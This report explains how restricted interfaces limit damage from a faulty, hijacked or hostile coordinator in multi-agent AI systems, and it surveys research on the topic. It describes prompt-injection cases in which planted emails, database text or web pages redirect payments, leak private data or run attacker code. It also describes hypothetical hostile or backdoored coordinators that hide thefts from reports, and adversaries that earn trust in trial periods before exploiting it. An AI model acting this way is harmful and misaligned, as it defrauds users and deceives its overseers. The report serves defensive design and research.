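# Isolating the coordinator in AI agent systems: how restricted interfaces limit the damage a misbehaving component can do

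## What is a coordinator, and what does isolating it mean?

A coordinator is the component of an AI system that breaks a task into parts, assigns them to other components, called executors, and combines the results. Coordinators are also called orchestrators, planners, managers or supervisors, and executors are also called workers or subagents. Isolating the coordinator means restricting what can pass between it and the rest of the system, to limit the harm a fault in it can do.

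The usual core of both is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. On its own it only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an AI agent system in much this way, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools and leaves it some discretion in using them. A tool is a program that the scaffolding runs when the model's output requests it, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer. In a common design, the model writes a plan and names an action, the scaffolding runs the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. In *Risk Analysis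 Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) caution that a word like "plan" means only that the model's output is something we would call a plan if a person had written it.

Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a retail chatbot that originally sent each customer query to a single specialised agent, which produced the whole answer. The redesign added a coordinator that interprets each request in the context of the conversation, chooses which agents to call and in what order, manages the calls, and merges the outputs into one reply. The retailer wanted agents that several teams could reuse, but the new design was slower, with a noticeable delay in early tests even with two agents.

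### One run of an office assistant

Suppose an office manager tells an AI assistant to pay the month's invoices. The assistant has one coordinator and three executors: a mail reader that can search the mailbox, a file store that holds purchase orders and supplier records, and a payments executor that can send money from the company's bank account. Twelve invoices have come in, including one for $1,240 from a paper supplier.

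| Step | Interface | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager to coordinator | The order to pay the month's invoices |
| 2 | Coordinator to mail reader | A request for every invoice received this month |
| 3 | Mail reader to coordinator | Twelve invoices, with the text of the covering messages |
| 4 | Coordinator to file store | A request for each supplier's purchase order and registered bank account |
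| 5 | File store to coordinator | Matching records for eleven suppliers, nothing for the twelfth |
| 6 | Coordinator to payments | Eleven orders, each with a payee, an amount and an account number |
| 7 | Payments to coordinator | Eleven confirmations from the bank |
| 8 | Coordinator to manager | A report: eleven invoices paid, one held back for lack of a purchase order |

The table shows four two-way interfaces. There may be others that no diagram shows, because an interface is everything that can pass between two components, including files, credentials and shared services. If the mail reader saves attachments in a folder that the file store also reads, that folder is an interface between those two executors that bypasses the coordinator. The mailbox is also open to the outside, so anyone who knows the address can put text into step 3.

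The coordinator in this run has no bank password, but it can still empty the account because the payments executor acts on whatever instruction arrives at step 6. The executor has seen neither the invoice nor the purchase order, so it has nothing to check the instruction against. Reid and colleagues point out more generally that executors usually can't see the full task, so when a coordinator divides the work badly or picks the wrong executor, the mistake harms all the work downstream.

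In security engineering, a component's blast radius is the set of resources and effects it can reach, if it is faulty or captured, before someone has to grant a new authorisation. The coordinator's blast radius includes everything its executors will do on its orders, even if it holds few permissions itself. A faulty mail reader can also cause a false payment by passing on wrong figures at step 3, but the coordinator can check those figures against the supplier records. No component makes a similar check on the coordinator. The manager could, but knows about the run only from what the coordinator wrote at step 8.

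### Honest error, hijacking and hostility

A coordinator can go wrong in three ways, and a defence that works for one may be useless for another.

An **honest error** is a mistake made without an attacker or a malicious goal. Say the paper supplier sends a reminder on the twentieth, and the coordinator treats it as a new invoice and orders a second payment of $1,240. Reid and colleagues give several reasons to expect such mistakes: a model may do well on a hard task and badly on a similar but easier one, small changes of wording can alter its output, and it can lose track of instructions during a long interaction. Errors can also spread, because an agent that receives a flawed result typically builds on it, where a human colleague might question it. In this example, the payments executor pays twice, the file store records two invoices as settled, and the final report shows no discrepancy.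 In July 2025 Reid and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organisations came from failures of competence like this one, though they advised readers to watch the evidence on deception as models improved.

A **hijacked coordinator** is an otherwise sound coordinator steered by hostile text. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data the model will read, and the model follows them. Suppose a thief posing as the paper supplier sends a message telling any assistant that handles it that the bank details have changed and the records are out of date. The mail reader passes the text along at step 3, and the $1,240 goes to the thief. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) cites a similar incident, in which one sentence in a vendor's invoice led a large company's assistant to forward its client database to an outside server. The account is second-hand and the company unnamed,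 so it is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.

Even a well-made model can obey instructions in a stranger's email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) attributes this weakness to the form of the input. The developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved email usually reach the model as one stream of text. Markers that label a passage as an instruction are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. A database avoids the equivalent problem by taking commands and data through separate channels. Bhattarai and Vu argue that any separation a model learns from content alone is forgeable, meaning that some hostile text will get through with a probability above zero. They only sketch the proof, and the probability could be very small. They say training can lower the rate of successful attacks, but argue that it cannot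 guarantee that every attack will fail.

A **hostile coordinator** pursues harmful goals of its own. Without any email prompting it, it adds a twelfth payment, to an account that belongs to no supplier, and leaves the payment out of its report. The cause might be corrupted training data, a backdoor that someone planted in the model, or an unintended objective learned in training. Designers can plan for this worst case without believing that any present model is hostile. Fokou bases an architecture on it, treating the model as fully untrusted whatever its safety training.

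NIST sorts these risks by cause into attacks through data (during training or in use), planted backdoors, and harm done by models that nobody has compromised. For interface design, it matters more whether the coordinator was sound before it read a hostile message. Prompt injection acts on a sound coordinator through the messages it reads, so screening them may help, and so may fixing the plan before any arrive. Neither defense works against a coordinator with a backdoor or a bad objective, which can do harm without receiving a hostile message. Good results against prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of safety against a hostile coordinator. However, a limit that holds against every order a coordinator could send works in both cases, because a hijacked coordinator may send the same orders as a hostile one.

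### Least privilege and the OpenSSH split

Computer security researchers were dealing with untrustworthy components long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles because, it argued, nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. The best known is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the permissions the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone misuses a permission. For agents, it also means limiting how long permissions last, since the payments executor needs access to the bank account only during a run.

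Several of the other principles apply to the invoice run. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything not expressly permitted. Mistakes in the list of permissions then tend to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions would let something through unnoticed. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including during start-up and maintenance. Least common mechanism means minimizing shared parts, such as the attachments folder, because each is a possible path for information. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend locks that need two separately held keys, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open them. They call this "separation of privilege", which is different from the similarly named technique of privilege separation.

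Privilege separation splits one program into parts with different permissions, so that capturing one part does not yield the permissions of the others. It answers a gap in least privilege: an attacker who takes over a program gets whatever permissions the program really did need. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, faced this gap in OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to distant computers. The process that served each connection had to keep full control of the machine throughout, because it proved the server's identity with a secret key and opened terminals for users. A single bug in it could give a stranger the machine. Their remedy was a small privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child process that does most of the work:

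1. A connection arrives. The server starts a monitor, and the monitor starts a child. The child drops its privileges, takes an otherwise unused user identity and has an empty directory for a file system. It then handles all the network traffic.
2. The two computers agree on encryption keys. The child must prove the server's identity, so it sends the monitor a hash, a short digest of the values exchanged so far, and receives a signature. The secret key never leaves the monitor.
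3. The remote user gives a name. The child cannot open the password database, so it forwards the name, and the monitor replies whether it is valid.
4. The user gives a password. The child forwards that too, and the monitor checks it and replies yes or no. Only the monitor's own check can complete the login.
5. The child exports the state of the session to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which takes on the permissions of the logged-in user and no others.
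6. A few privileged requests remain possible after login. For a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes the child access to that one device.

The monitor keeps a table of valid requests, which changes as the session advances. For example, the child cannot submit a password until the key exchange has finished. If the monitor receives a request that is not in the table, it shuts down.

Provos and colleagues changed only about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000, and the time for a login with compression rose from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. About two thirds of the code, including libraries, then ran without special privileges. From this they estimated that two thirds of new bugs would not give an attacker extra privileges, which assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. They also warned that attackers would target the interface next, since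 a compromised child process can still send malformed requests. OpenSSH's developers have continued this work. The mailing-list post *Splitting sshd* gives the eventual aim as completely dividing privileged and unprivileged code into different programs, and a more recent release tightened the checks on what the separated processes pass to one another.

### Where the coordinator belongs

The coordinator belongs in the child's place, even though it seems to be in charge like the monitor. It can request a payment but can't make one or hold the bank password. The monitor deserves trust because it is small, follows fixed rules and never deals with the network directly. The coordinator is a large model that nobody can audit line by line, and it takes in text from strangers. Fokou draws this parallel with OpenSSH explicitly. Bhattarai and Vu describe the same arrangement as a sequence in which the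 model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a policy gate allows or refuses it, and trusted software executes what the gate allows. A policy gate is ordinary code outside the model that applies fixed rules to each proposed action, so persuasive text can't change its decision.

The parallel weakens because the monitor can look up whether a password is right, while whether a company ought to pay an invoice is often a matter of judgment that fixed rules settle only partly. A gate can refuse a payment to an account that is missing from the supplier records, but it will pass a payment to a real supplier for paper that never arrived. OpenSSH has the same limit, since an attacker who captures the child process after login can do anything the logged-in user may do. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design stops forbidden actions but that permitted ones can still cause harm.

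Designers can take four measures. They can separate planning from acting, so that the coordinator proposes a payment and other software approves or rejects it. They can restrict the interfaces, for example by having step 6 carry the number of a registered supplier instead of a free-form account number. They can divide coordination, so that one component chooses the payees and another writes the report. And they can have people make key decisions, such as whether to approve a new bank account, with the manager seeing the supplier's own documents as well as the coordinator's summary of them.

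## How much more damage can a coordinator do than an executor?

How much damage a coordinator can do depends on whether the executors follow its orders. Researchers have tested the effect of position by making one agent misbehave at different places in a group. In the most direct comparison, an adversary in the central position spoiled about twice as many answers as one in a group where everybody talks to everybody, and nearly three times as many as one at the edge. A benchmark of harmful actions also ranks coordinators as the most effective adversaries. In older experiments where the boss was sound and another member was faulty, groups with a boss lost the least accuracy, but this result doesn't measure the damage a faulty boss can do.

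### One adversary in three positions

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) gave groups of six language-model agents multiple-choice questions, some testing common sense and some asking which software tool fits a request. Each agent first answered alone by giving a probability to every option. Over the next ten rounds, it read its neighbours' messages and revised those probabilities. One of the six was an adversary, prompted to treat a random wrong answer as its own belief, keep defending it and rebut the others.

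The experiment varied which agents could exchange messages. In a star, a common layout for systems with a coordinator, one agent (the hub) exchanges messages with five others (the leaves), which receive messages only from the hub. In a fully connected group, every agent receives messages from every other. The adversary was the hub of a star, a leaf of a star, or a member of a fully connected group, where all positions are equivalent.

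Abedini and colleagues kept only the questions that all the sound agents got right without an adversary, to separate the adversary's effect from ordinary mistakes. Their attack success rate is the share of the sound agents' answers to these questions that changed from right to wrong. At round ten, it averaged 0.65 with the adversary at the hub, 0.33 in the fully connected group and 0.24 with the adversary at a leaf. The averages cover six models, both sets of questions and four sets of character traits for the sound agents. This ranking held across the model families, although some models were much easier to mislead than others.

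The hub in this experiment could not assign work or give orders. Its only advantage was that every message a leaf received came from the hub. An office assistant's coordinator has the same advantage and can also give orders. But executors rarely debate an instruction for ten rounds, so 0.65 is not an estimate of how often a payments executor would carry out a dishonest order.

### The arithmetic of persuasion

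Abedini and colleagues explain the ranking with a formula that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed in the social sciences to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. An agent's next belief is a weighted mix of what it thought before the discussion, what it thinks now, and what its neighbours think now:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

- i is the agent revising its belief, j stands for each of its neighbours in turn, and t is the number of the round.
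- bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief at round t. In the experiments this is a set of probabilities, one for each answer option.
- sᵢ is the agent's prior, meaning its belief before the discussion starts.
- γᵢ (gamma) is stubbornness, a number from 0 to 1. It is the weight that the prior keeps in every round, however long the discussion lasts.
- αᵢ (alpha) is self-weight, also from 0 to 1. It divides what stubbornness leaves over between the agent's own current belief and its neighbours' beliefs.
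- wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that agent i gives to neighbour j. The sign Σⱼ means adding up over all neighbours, and the shares come to 1.

A small example shows where the hub's advantage comes from. It applies Abedini and colleagues' formula to illustrative values, but the calculation is not in their paper.

Here, belief means confidence in the adversary's wrong answer. The adversary's belief stays at 1. The other five agents are sound. Each has a prior of 0, a stubbornness of 0.3 and a self-weight of 0.5, and weights its neighbours equally. Because the prior is 0, the first term vanishes, and each of the other two gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A sound agent's next belief is therefore 0.35 times its current belief plus 0.35 times the average belief of its neighbours.

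When the adversary is at the hub, it is each leaf's only neighbour, and its belief is always 1. Each leaf's belief rises from 0 to 0.35 in the first round and to 0.47 in the second. It settles at 0.54, the solution to x = 0.35x + 0.35.

In the fully connected group, each sound agent has five neighbours, of which one is the adversary and four are sound agents with the same belief x. The sound agents keep moving one another's beliefs back towards the right answer, and they settle where x = 0.35x + 0.35(0.2 + 0.8x), which gives x = 0.19.

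An adversary at a leaf can influence the other agents only through the hub, which is well-behaved and also takes input from four well-behaved leaves. The hub settles near 0.14. Those four leaves take input only from the hub and settle near 0.08. The average across the five well-behaved agents is 0.09.

| Adversary's position | Others' average belief in the wrong answer (worked example) | Measured attack success rate |
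|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected group | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The middle column is a degree of belief and the right-hand column a share of answers, so only their order is comparable.

Abedini and colleagues also derive when an adversary takes over, meaning that its prior accounts for more than half of the group's average final belief, including the adversary's own. With the example's values, an adversary at the hub has already taken over. An adversary in the fully connected group would need 57% of every other agent's attention to do so, but an equal split gives it 20%. An adversary at a leaf could not take over even if the hub listened to no other agent.

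In the formula, at least, adding executors does not reduce the influence of a bad hub. With 100 agents instead of six, the leaves of a bad hub still settle at 0.54, because each receives input only from the hub. In a fully connected group of 100, the sound members settle near 0.01. In experiments with four to eight agents, Abedini and colleagues found that larger groups generally resisted better, but that size could not fully offset having an adversary at the hub.

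The leaves' stubbornness protects them. If it is zero, every sound agent ends up at 1 in all three layouts, and the layout affects only how long that takes. The payments executor in the invoice run is close to this case, because it sees only the order and has no opinion of its own. Abedini and colleagues suggest raising stubbornness through strict instructions or by grounding an agent in verified external data, which for the payments executor could mean direct access to the register of suppliers. However, stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and an agent that is both stubborn and wrong pulls the others toward its wrong opinion.

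Another remedy is to have agents give less attention to colleagues with a bad record. In the formula, this does nothing against a bad hub, because the hub is a leaf's only source and its share of the leaf's attention is always 1. Abedini and colleagues tested a version in which the system's owner scored each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers, then showed the score beside that agent's messages. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the attack success rate fell from 0.19 without the defence to 0.02 with it. But when the adversary answered the warm-up questions correctly and attacked only afterwards, the rate rose to 0.83. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions brought it down to 0.35. These rates are averages over the three layouts, so they don't show whether a low score would make a leaf doubt its only source. The rise to 0.83 is still a warning that a hostile coordinator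 can gain trust by behaving well during a known trial period, then exploit it.

The agents in these experiments never calculate any of this. Abedini and colleagues fitted the formula to the agents' stated beliefs afterwards, and it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. When they fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. The formula describes debates over multiple-choice answers well, but it doesn't cover orders, tools or money.

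### From wrong answers to harmful actions

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested actions directly. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five simulated settings: travel planning, a personal assistant, a financial newspaper, a small software company and a debating group. Every setting except the debating group has a coordinator, which is a planner in the first two, a chief editor at the newspaper and a CEO at the software company. The tools are imitations, so they move no real money and send no real email. The benchmark centers on a list of 238 harmful actions, such as buying a product without permission, deleting a user's files or putting a false claim into an article.

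Each agent took a turn as the adversary, prompted to keep doing its normal job while getting the other agents to carry out one of the harmful actions. A run ended when the coordinator closed it or after 50 turns. After each run, a program searched the relevant messages and tool calls for the target action. The program's results matched a human evaluation in 98% of 100 sampled runs.

Depending on the model, between 40% and 82% of the harmful actions succeeded. These rates are high partly because Nöther and colleagues counted an action as a success if an adversary in at least one position brought it about. A model can therefore have a rate of 80% even if adversaries in most positions usually fail.

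In an appendix comparing the roles, the planner, the chief editor and the CEO were the most effective adversaries. Specialists such as weather agents, researchers and browsers were less effective and harder to manipulate. Nöther and colleagues suggest that this comes from the power that goes with each role. Other agents expect a coordinator to hand out tasks, but a dangerous request from a weather agent looks odd. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

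In two of their transcripts, the adversarial coordinator could redefine the task to include the harmful action, while the adversarial executor needed the coordinator's cooperation. At the newspaper, the target action was to produce an image of a guru who knows all the answers. The chief editor picks the topic, so the adversary in that post commissioned an article on why investors follow gurus, which made the image a normal part of the work. (The transcript marks the editor one level down as an adversary too, so the chief editor may have had help.) At the software company, the adversary was a code reviewer that had to get a particular library into a program and could speak only to the CEO. It twice added the suggestion to otherwise sensible feedback. The CEO passed it on, and the programmer imported a library with almost the right name.

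The ranking leaves out what an adversary can do by itself. Nöther and colleagues dropped every case in which the adversary was also the agent that the attack targeted, because success would have been trivial. That removes cases such as a coordinator putting a dangerous activity into its own travel plan, but also the cases in which an executor with a powerful tool is most dangerous. In the invoice run, a hostile payments executor could empty the account without persuading anyone, which makes it at least as dangerous as a hostile coordinator for that act.

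The coordinator can do more kinds of damage. It can also have the mail reader search for confidential messages and have the file store change a supplier's record, and it can leave the theft out of the report where the manager might otherwise learn of it. How much more damage it can do therefore depends on which executor it is compared with. It can do far more than a weather agent, but it may not be able to cause a much larger cash loss than the one executor that can send money.

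The adversary's success rate was often higher with more capable models. It rose from 62% with GPT-4o mini to 76% with the stronger GPT-4.1, and from 68% with a small version of Meta's Llama to 82% with a large one. The adversary always ran on the same model as the other agents, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from a better manipulator and how much from more compliant targets. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had the lowest overall rate at 40%, but its rate in travel planning was 95%.

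Nöther and colleagues also tested a guardian agent that reads the messages between agents and stops the run if it judges the sender to be adversarial. This cut the attack success rate by 27% with GPT-4.1 and by 63% with a Mistral model. If coordinators succeed because their orders look normal, those orders should be the hardest for a guardian to catch.

### Hierarchies and faults below the top

The result that seems to favour coordinators comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024). It is mainly of historical interest because its main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of organising agents: linear, where work passes down a chain; flat, where the agents talk back and forth; and hierarchical, where a higher-level agent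 sits above the others. They tested two existing systems of each kind on programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging texts.

Huang and colleagues made one agent at a time faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by using software to put errors into its messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. They concluded that designers should prefer hierarchies.

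Huang and colleagues made a debater faulty in one hierarchical system and a solver faulty in the other. The judge and the critic, which gave the final answers, stayed sound throughout. Huang and colleagues attribute the good result to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. This supports having a sound coordinator, but it doesn't show how much damage a faulty one can do.

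They also ran smaller tests with the fault higher up, and the scores were lower each time. Camel is a programming system in which one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. Its score fell from 62.2 to 29.3 with a faulty worker and to 25.3 with a faulty instructor. MetaGPT imitates a software company, and its score fell from 50.0 to 26.8 with a faulty engineer and to 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The extra loss from a fault at the higher level is weak evidence, because four or five points is only seven or eight problems on a test of 164.

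Huang and colleagues classify neither of those systems as hierarchical. They do classify AgentVerse that way, and they tested it on 50 arithmetic questions with two agents faulty at once. When they rewrote the instructions for the solver and the critic, the system answered seven questions correctly (14%). When they rewrote the instructions for the solver and the planner, it answered one correctly (2%). But when software inserted the errors into the same pairs instead, the system answered seven (14%) and six (12%) correctly, respectively. Huang and colleagues report no AgentVerse run with only the planner faulty.

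The experiment by Abedini and colleagues fills this gap by moving one adversary around an otherwise unchanged star. The adversary's success rate was 0.24 when it was at a leaf, compared with 0.33 in the fully connected group. At the hub, its success rate was 0.65, so the star gave both the best and the worst result. This is good evidence that a hierarchy helps when the fault lies below the coordinator and makes matters worse when the coordinator is at fault, although the experiment tested debates over answers, not work that a coordinator had assigned.

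Huang and colleagues give one reason why faults at the top do more harm. In Camel, the worker has trouble recognising bad instructions because its role is to follow them. One of their remedies is to tell every agent that it may challenge what it receives. In a three-agent programming system, rewriting the coder's instructions cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and permission to challenge brought it back to 70.7. Adding an inspector that checks and corrects every message raised it to 75.0. But the faulty agent was again a worker, not the coordinator. A payments executor would find it harder to challenge its coordinator than a tester would to challenge a coder, because the tester can examine the code while the executor sees only the order.

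### Reach and frequency

In all three studies, the researchers made an agent misbehave by instructing it to or by corrupting its messages. The results show how far the harm spreads if a coordinator goes wrong, but not how often coordinators go wrong. A success rate of 0.65 at the hub therefore does not mean that coordinators are dangerous 65% of the time, or that they fail more often than executors.

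Testing with an agent instructed to misbehave may also underestimate or overestimate the damage a real coordinator could do. The adversary in BAD-ACTS works from a short prompt and has no chance to practise, so a coordinator that had learned in training to pursue its own goals might do considerably more damage. A coordinator that is only mistaken might do less, because it does not keep arguing against every objection, and an executor that notices the mistake may be able to correct it. The other agents in these experiments were also easy to exploit in one respect, because the tools they held had little protection beyond the agents' own judgment. A policy gate would stop some of the orders that such agents carry out.

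The choice of design depends partly on how often the coordinator is the bad agent. By this report's own calculation from the averages in Abedini and colleagues, a star and a fully connected group would be equally risky if the coordinator were the bad agent in about 22% of cases. If faults struck the six agents at random, it would be the bad one in 17% of cases, and the star would be slightly safer, with the bad agent's expected success rate at 0.31 against 0.33. An operator can improve those odds by giving the coordinator the best model and the closest monitoring, which is affordable for one component. But an attacker who knows the layout will target the coordinator, and in the invoice run a stranger can do that by sending an email.

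## How can a coordinator be protected from what it reads?

The most reliable protection is to keep outside text away from the model that plans, because a coordinator that never reads a stranger's email can't obey instructions in it. Three designs build on this idea. Plan-then-execute fixes the plan before any outside data arrives. The dual-model pattern lets the planner handle outside data only by reference. CaMeL adds a record of where each piece of data came from and a check before every tool call. In tests, CaMeL has stopped nearly every prompt injection, but it also completes fewer ordinary tasks. All three designs assume that the planner itself is sound.

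### Hostile text in a trusted report

In the invoice run, the mail reader opens the messages and the coordinator receives only its report. This doesn't reliably protect the coordinator, because a report can make hostile text more convincing. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes tests of this on three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A user made a harmless request, such as reading a web page, and the page contained hostile text posing as a technical error. The executor that read the page passed the supposed error on to the coordinator, which tried to finish the task by having an executor run the attacker's code.

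Triedman and colleagues report that attacks using a hostile web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Older prompt injections, which simply tell a model to do something else, succeeded at most 1% of the time. The difference arises because coordinators use status reports and error messages to decide what to do next, so hostile text in that form looks like ordinary information about the task. Security engineers call a coordinator fooled this way a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

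Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as harmful and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success to the coordinator, which ordered the code to run. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. A version of AutoGen that calls its agents in a fixed order was about as vulnerable as the versions with a coordinator, so removing the coordinator would not have solved the problem.

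*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) added access control, which many businesses already use. The coordinator directed one executor that queried a staff database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers, and the database executor could open the private table only when the person using the system had permission. The attacker lacked that permission but could put text in the public table. When an authorised employee later asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database executor read the planted text, fetched the private numbers and passed them to the coordinator with a request to send them on. The coordinator then had the other executor email them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed but didn't stop the attack, because the employee using the system had permission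 to open the private table.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and calculated the average number of questions per leak. GPT-4.1 mini leaked once every 4 to 9 questions, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once every 9 to 20 questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked only once overall, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. However, Sonnet 4 did leak in a variant without the email executor, where the planted text asked for the private data to be put in the public table. On the smallest database, that attack worked about once in 78 questions.

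### Weak readers under a strong coordinator

Using the best model for the coordinator is not enough to protect it. When Naik and colleagues put Sonnet 4 in charge of executors running on GPT-4.1 mini, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. With the models swapped, it leaked at most once in 84 questions, and in most settings never. In the first setup, the weaker executor had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the coordinator.

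The same thing can happen without any hidden instruction. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked 180 two-option questions about invented facts, with the answers held in a store of files. Beside each genuine record they planted forged ones with an implausible date and no reference number. The coordinator either searched the files itself or relied on a subagent's report. The table shows how many of the 180 questions the system got right without the forgery but then got wrong by adopting the forged answer.

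| Product and forgery | Coordinator reads the files | Weaker model reads them, no coordinator | Coordinator relies on the weaker model | Coordinator relies on an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a false expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a false expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did no harm when the subagent was as capable as the coordinator, but a weaker subagent often left signs of forgery out of its reports. When several forgeries appeared together, the coordinator in Claude Code detected the missing reference number in all 180 runs in which it read the files itself. The weaker subagent included it in only 96 of 180 reports.

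Wang and Mannby limit the finding to forgeries that the coordinator would have caught by itself. When they removed the telltale signs from a forged correction notice, Claude Code's coordinator failed on 175 questions by itself and on 173 with a subagent. They also had to force the coordinators to delegate, by withholding file tools in Claude Code and by giving instructions in Codex. Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed everywhere they tried them. False records are therefore a different problem from prompt injection, and a defence against hidden instructions may do nothing to stop them.

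### Fixing the plan before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a consequential action once a model has read it. They doubt that any general-purpose agent can meet this standard with today's language models, so they describe patterns that limit what an agent can do.

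In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any outside data. Working only from the manager's order, the coordinator in the invoice run would plan to fetch this month's invoices, look up each supplier and purchase order, make the payments and write the report. The surrounding software then permits only those calls. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the client database, the coordinator can't follow it, because the plan has no step for sending email.

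The thief posing as the paper supplier can still succeed without adding a step to the plan. The plan already includes a payment, and the model takes the account number from the invoices it has just read. If it acts on the message about changed bank details, it pays the thief.

The more the plan can settle in advance, the more this pattern protects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The user has named the recipient, so a malicious calendar entry can't redirect the email, although it can change its contents. The office manager names no payees, amounts or accounts, so the plan leaves open the details a thief would want to change.

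### Handling data by reference

The software developer Simon Willison proposed a stronger separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). It uses two models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software between them stores the quarantined model's output under a label and passes only the label to the privileged model.

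For the seventh invoice, the privileged model might issue instructions to extract the account number from $message-7, store it as $account-7, and send a payment to $account-7. The software inserts the real number when it calls the payments executor. The thief's message reaches only the quarantined model, which can't pay anyone or change the plan. The privileged model can keep working while results come in, because labels such as $account-7 contain no text from the email.

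The quarantined part can be restricted further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that looks through files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. The assistant gives each file to a separate model, which can answer only whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file.

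The dual-model pattern fails for payments, which need more than a yes or no. The quarantined model still reads the thief's message and can return the thief's account number. The privileged model then correctly orders a payment to $account-7, but the software inserts the thief's number. The attacker has changed an argument (a value passed to a tool) without changing the plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), Willison credits the developers of CaMeL with finding this flaw in his design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can have the document sent elsewhere.

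### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented CaMeL in March 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It keeps the two models and adds a way to check arguments. The privileged model, here called the planner, writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the invoice run, a simplified program might look like this:

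```
messages = search_mail("invoices received this month")
for message in messages:
    invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the supplier, amount and account number", message)
    order = find_purchase_order(invoice.supplier)
    if order.found:
        send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
    else:
        hold_back(invoice)
```

The planner writes all of this from the manager's order and the descriptions of the tools, before anything opens the mailbox. The program then runs as follows:

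1. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, works through the program line by line. It makes the tool calls itself, so neither model has direct access to the mailbox or the bank.
2. When the program needs something from a message, the interpreter calls the quarantined model. That model must answer in a set format, in this case a supplier, an amount and an account number.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. One label records the value's sources and another records who may read it. A value calculated from other values takes on their labels, so an account number extracted from an outsider's email still counts as coming from that email.
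4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their labels. The policy allows or refuses the call. A system can also be set up to ask the user about doubtful cases.

Suppose the payment policy accepts an account number only if the manager supplied it or it matches the supplier register. The quarantined model returns the thief's number, and the program requests a payment to it. The policy blocks the payment because the label shows that the number came from an email and the register has no match. An ordinary policy gate would check the proposed payment without any record of where its details came from. With labels, a rule can accept a new account number from the manager but refuse the same number from an email.

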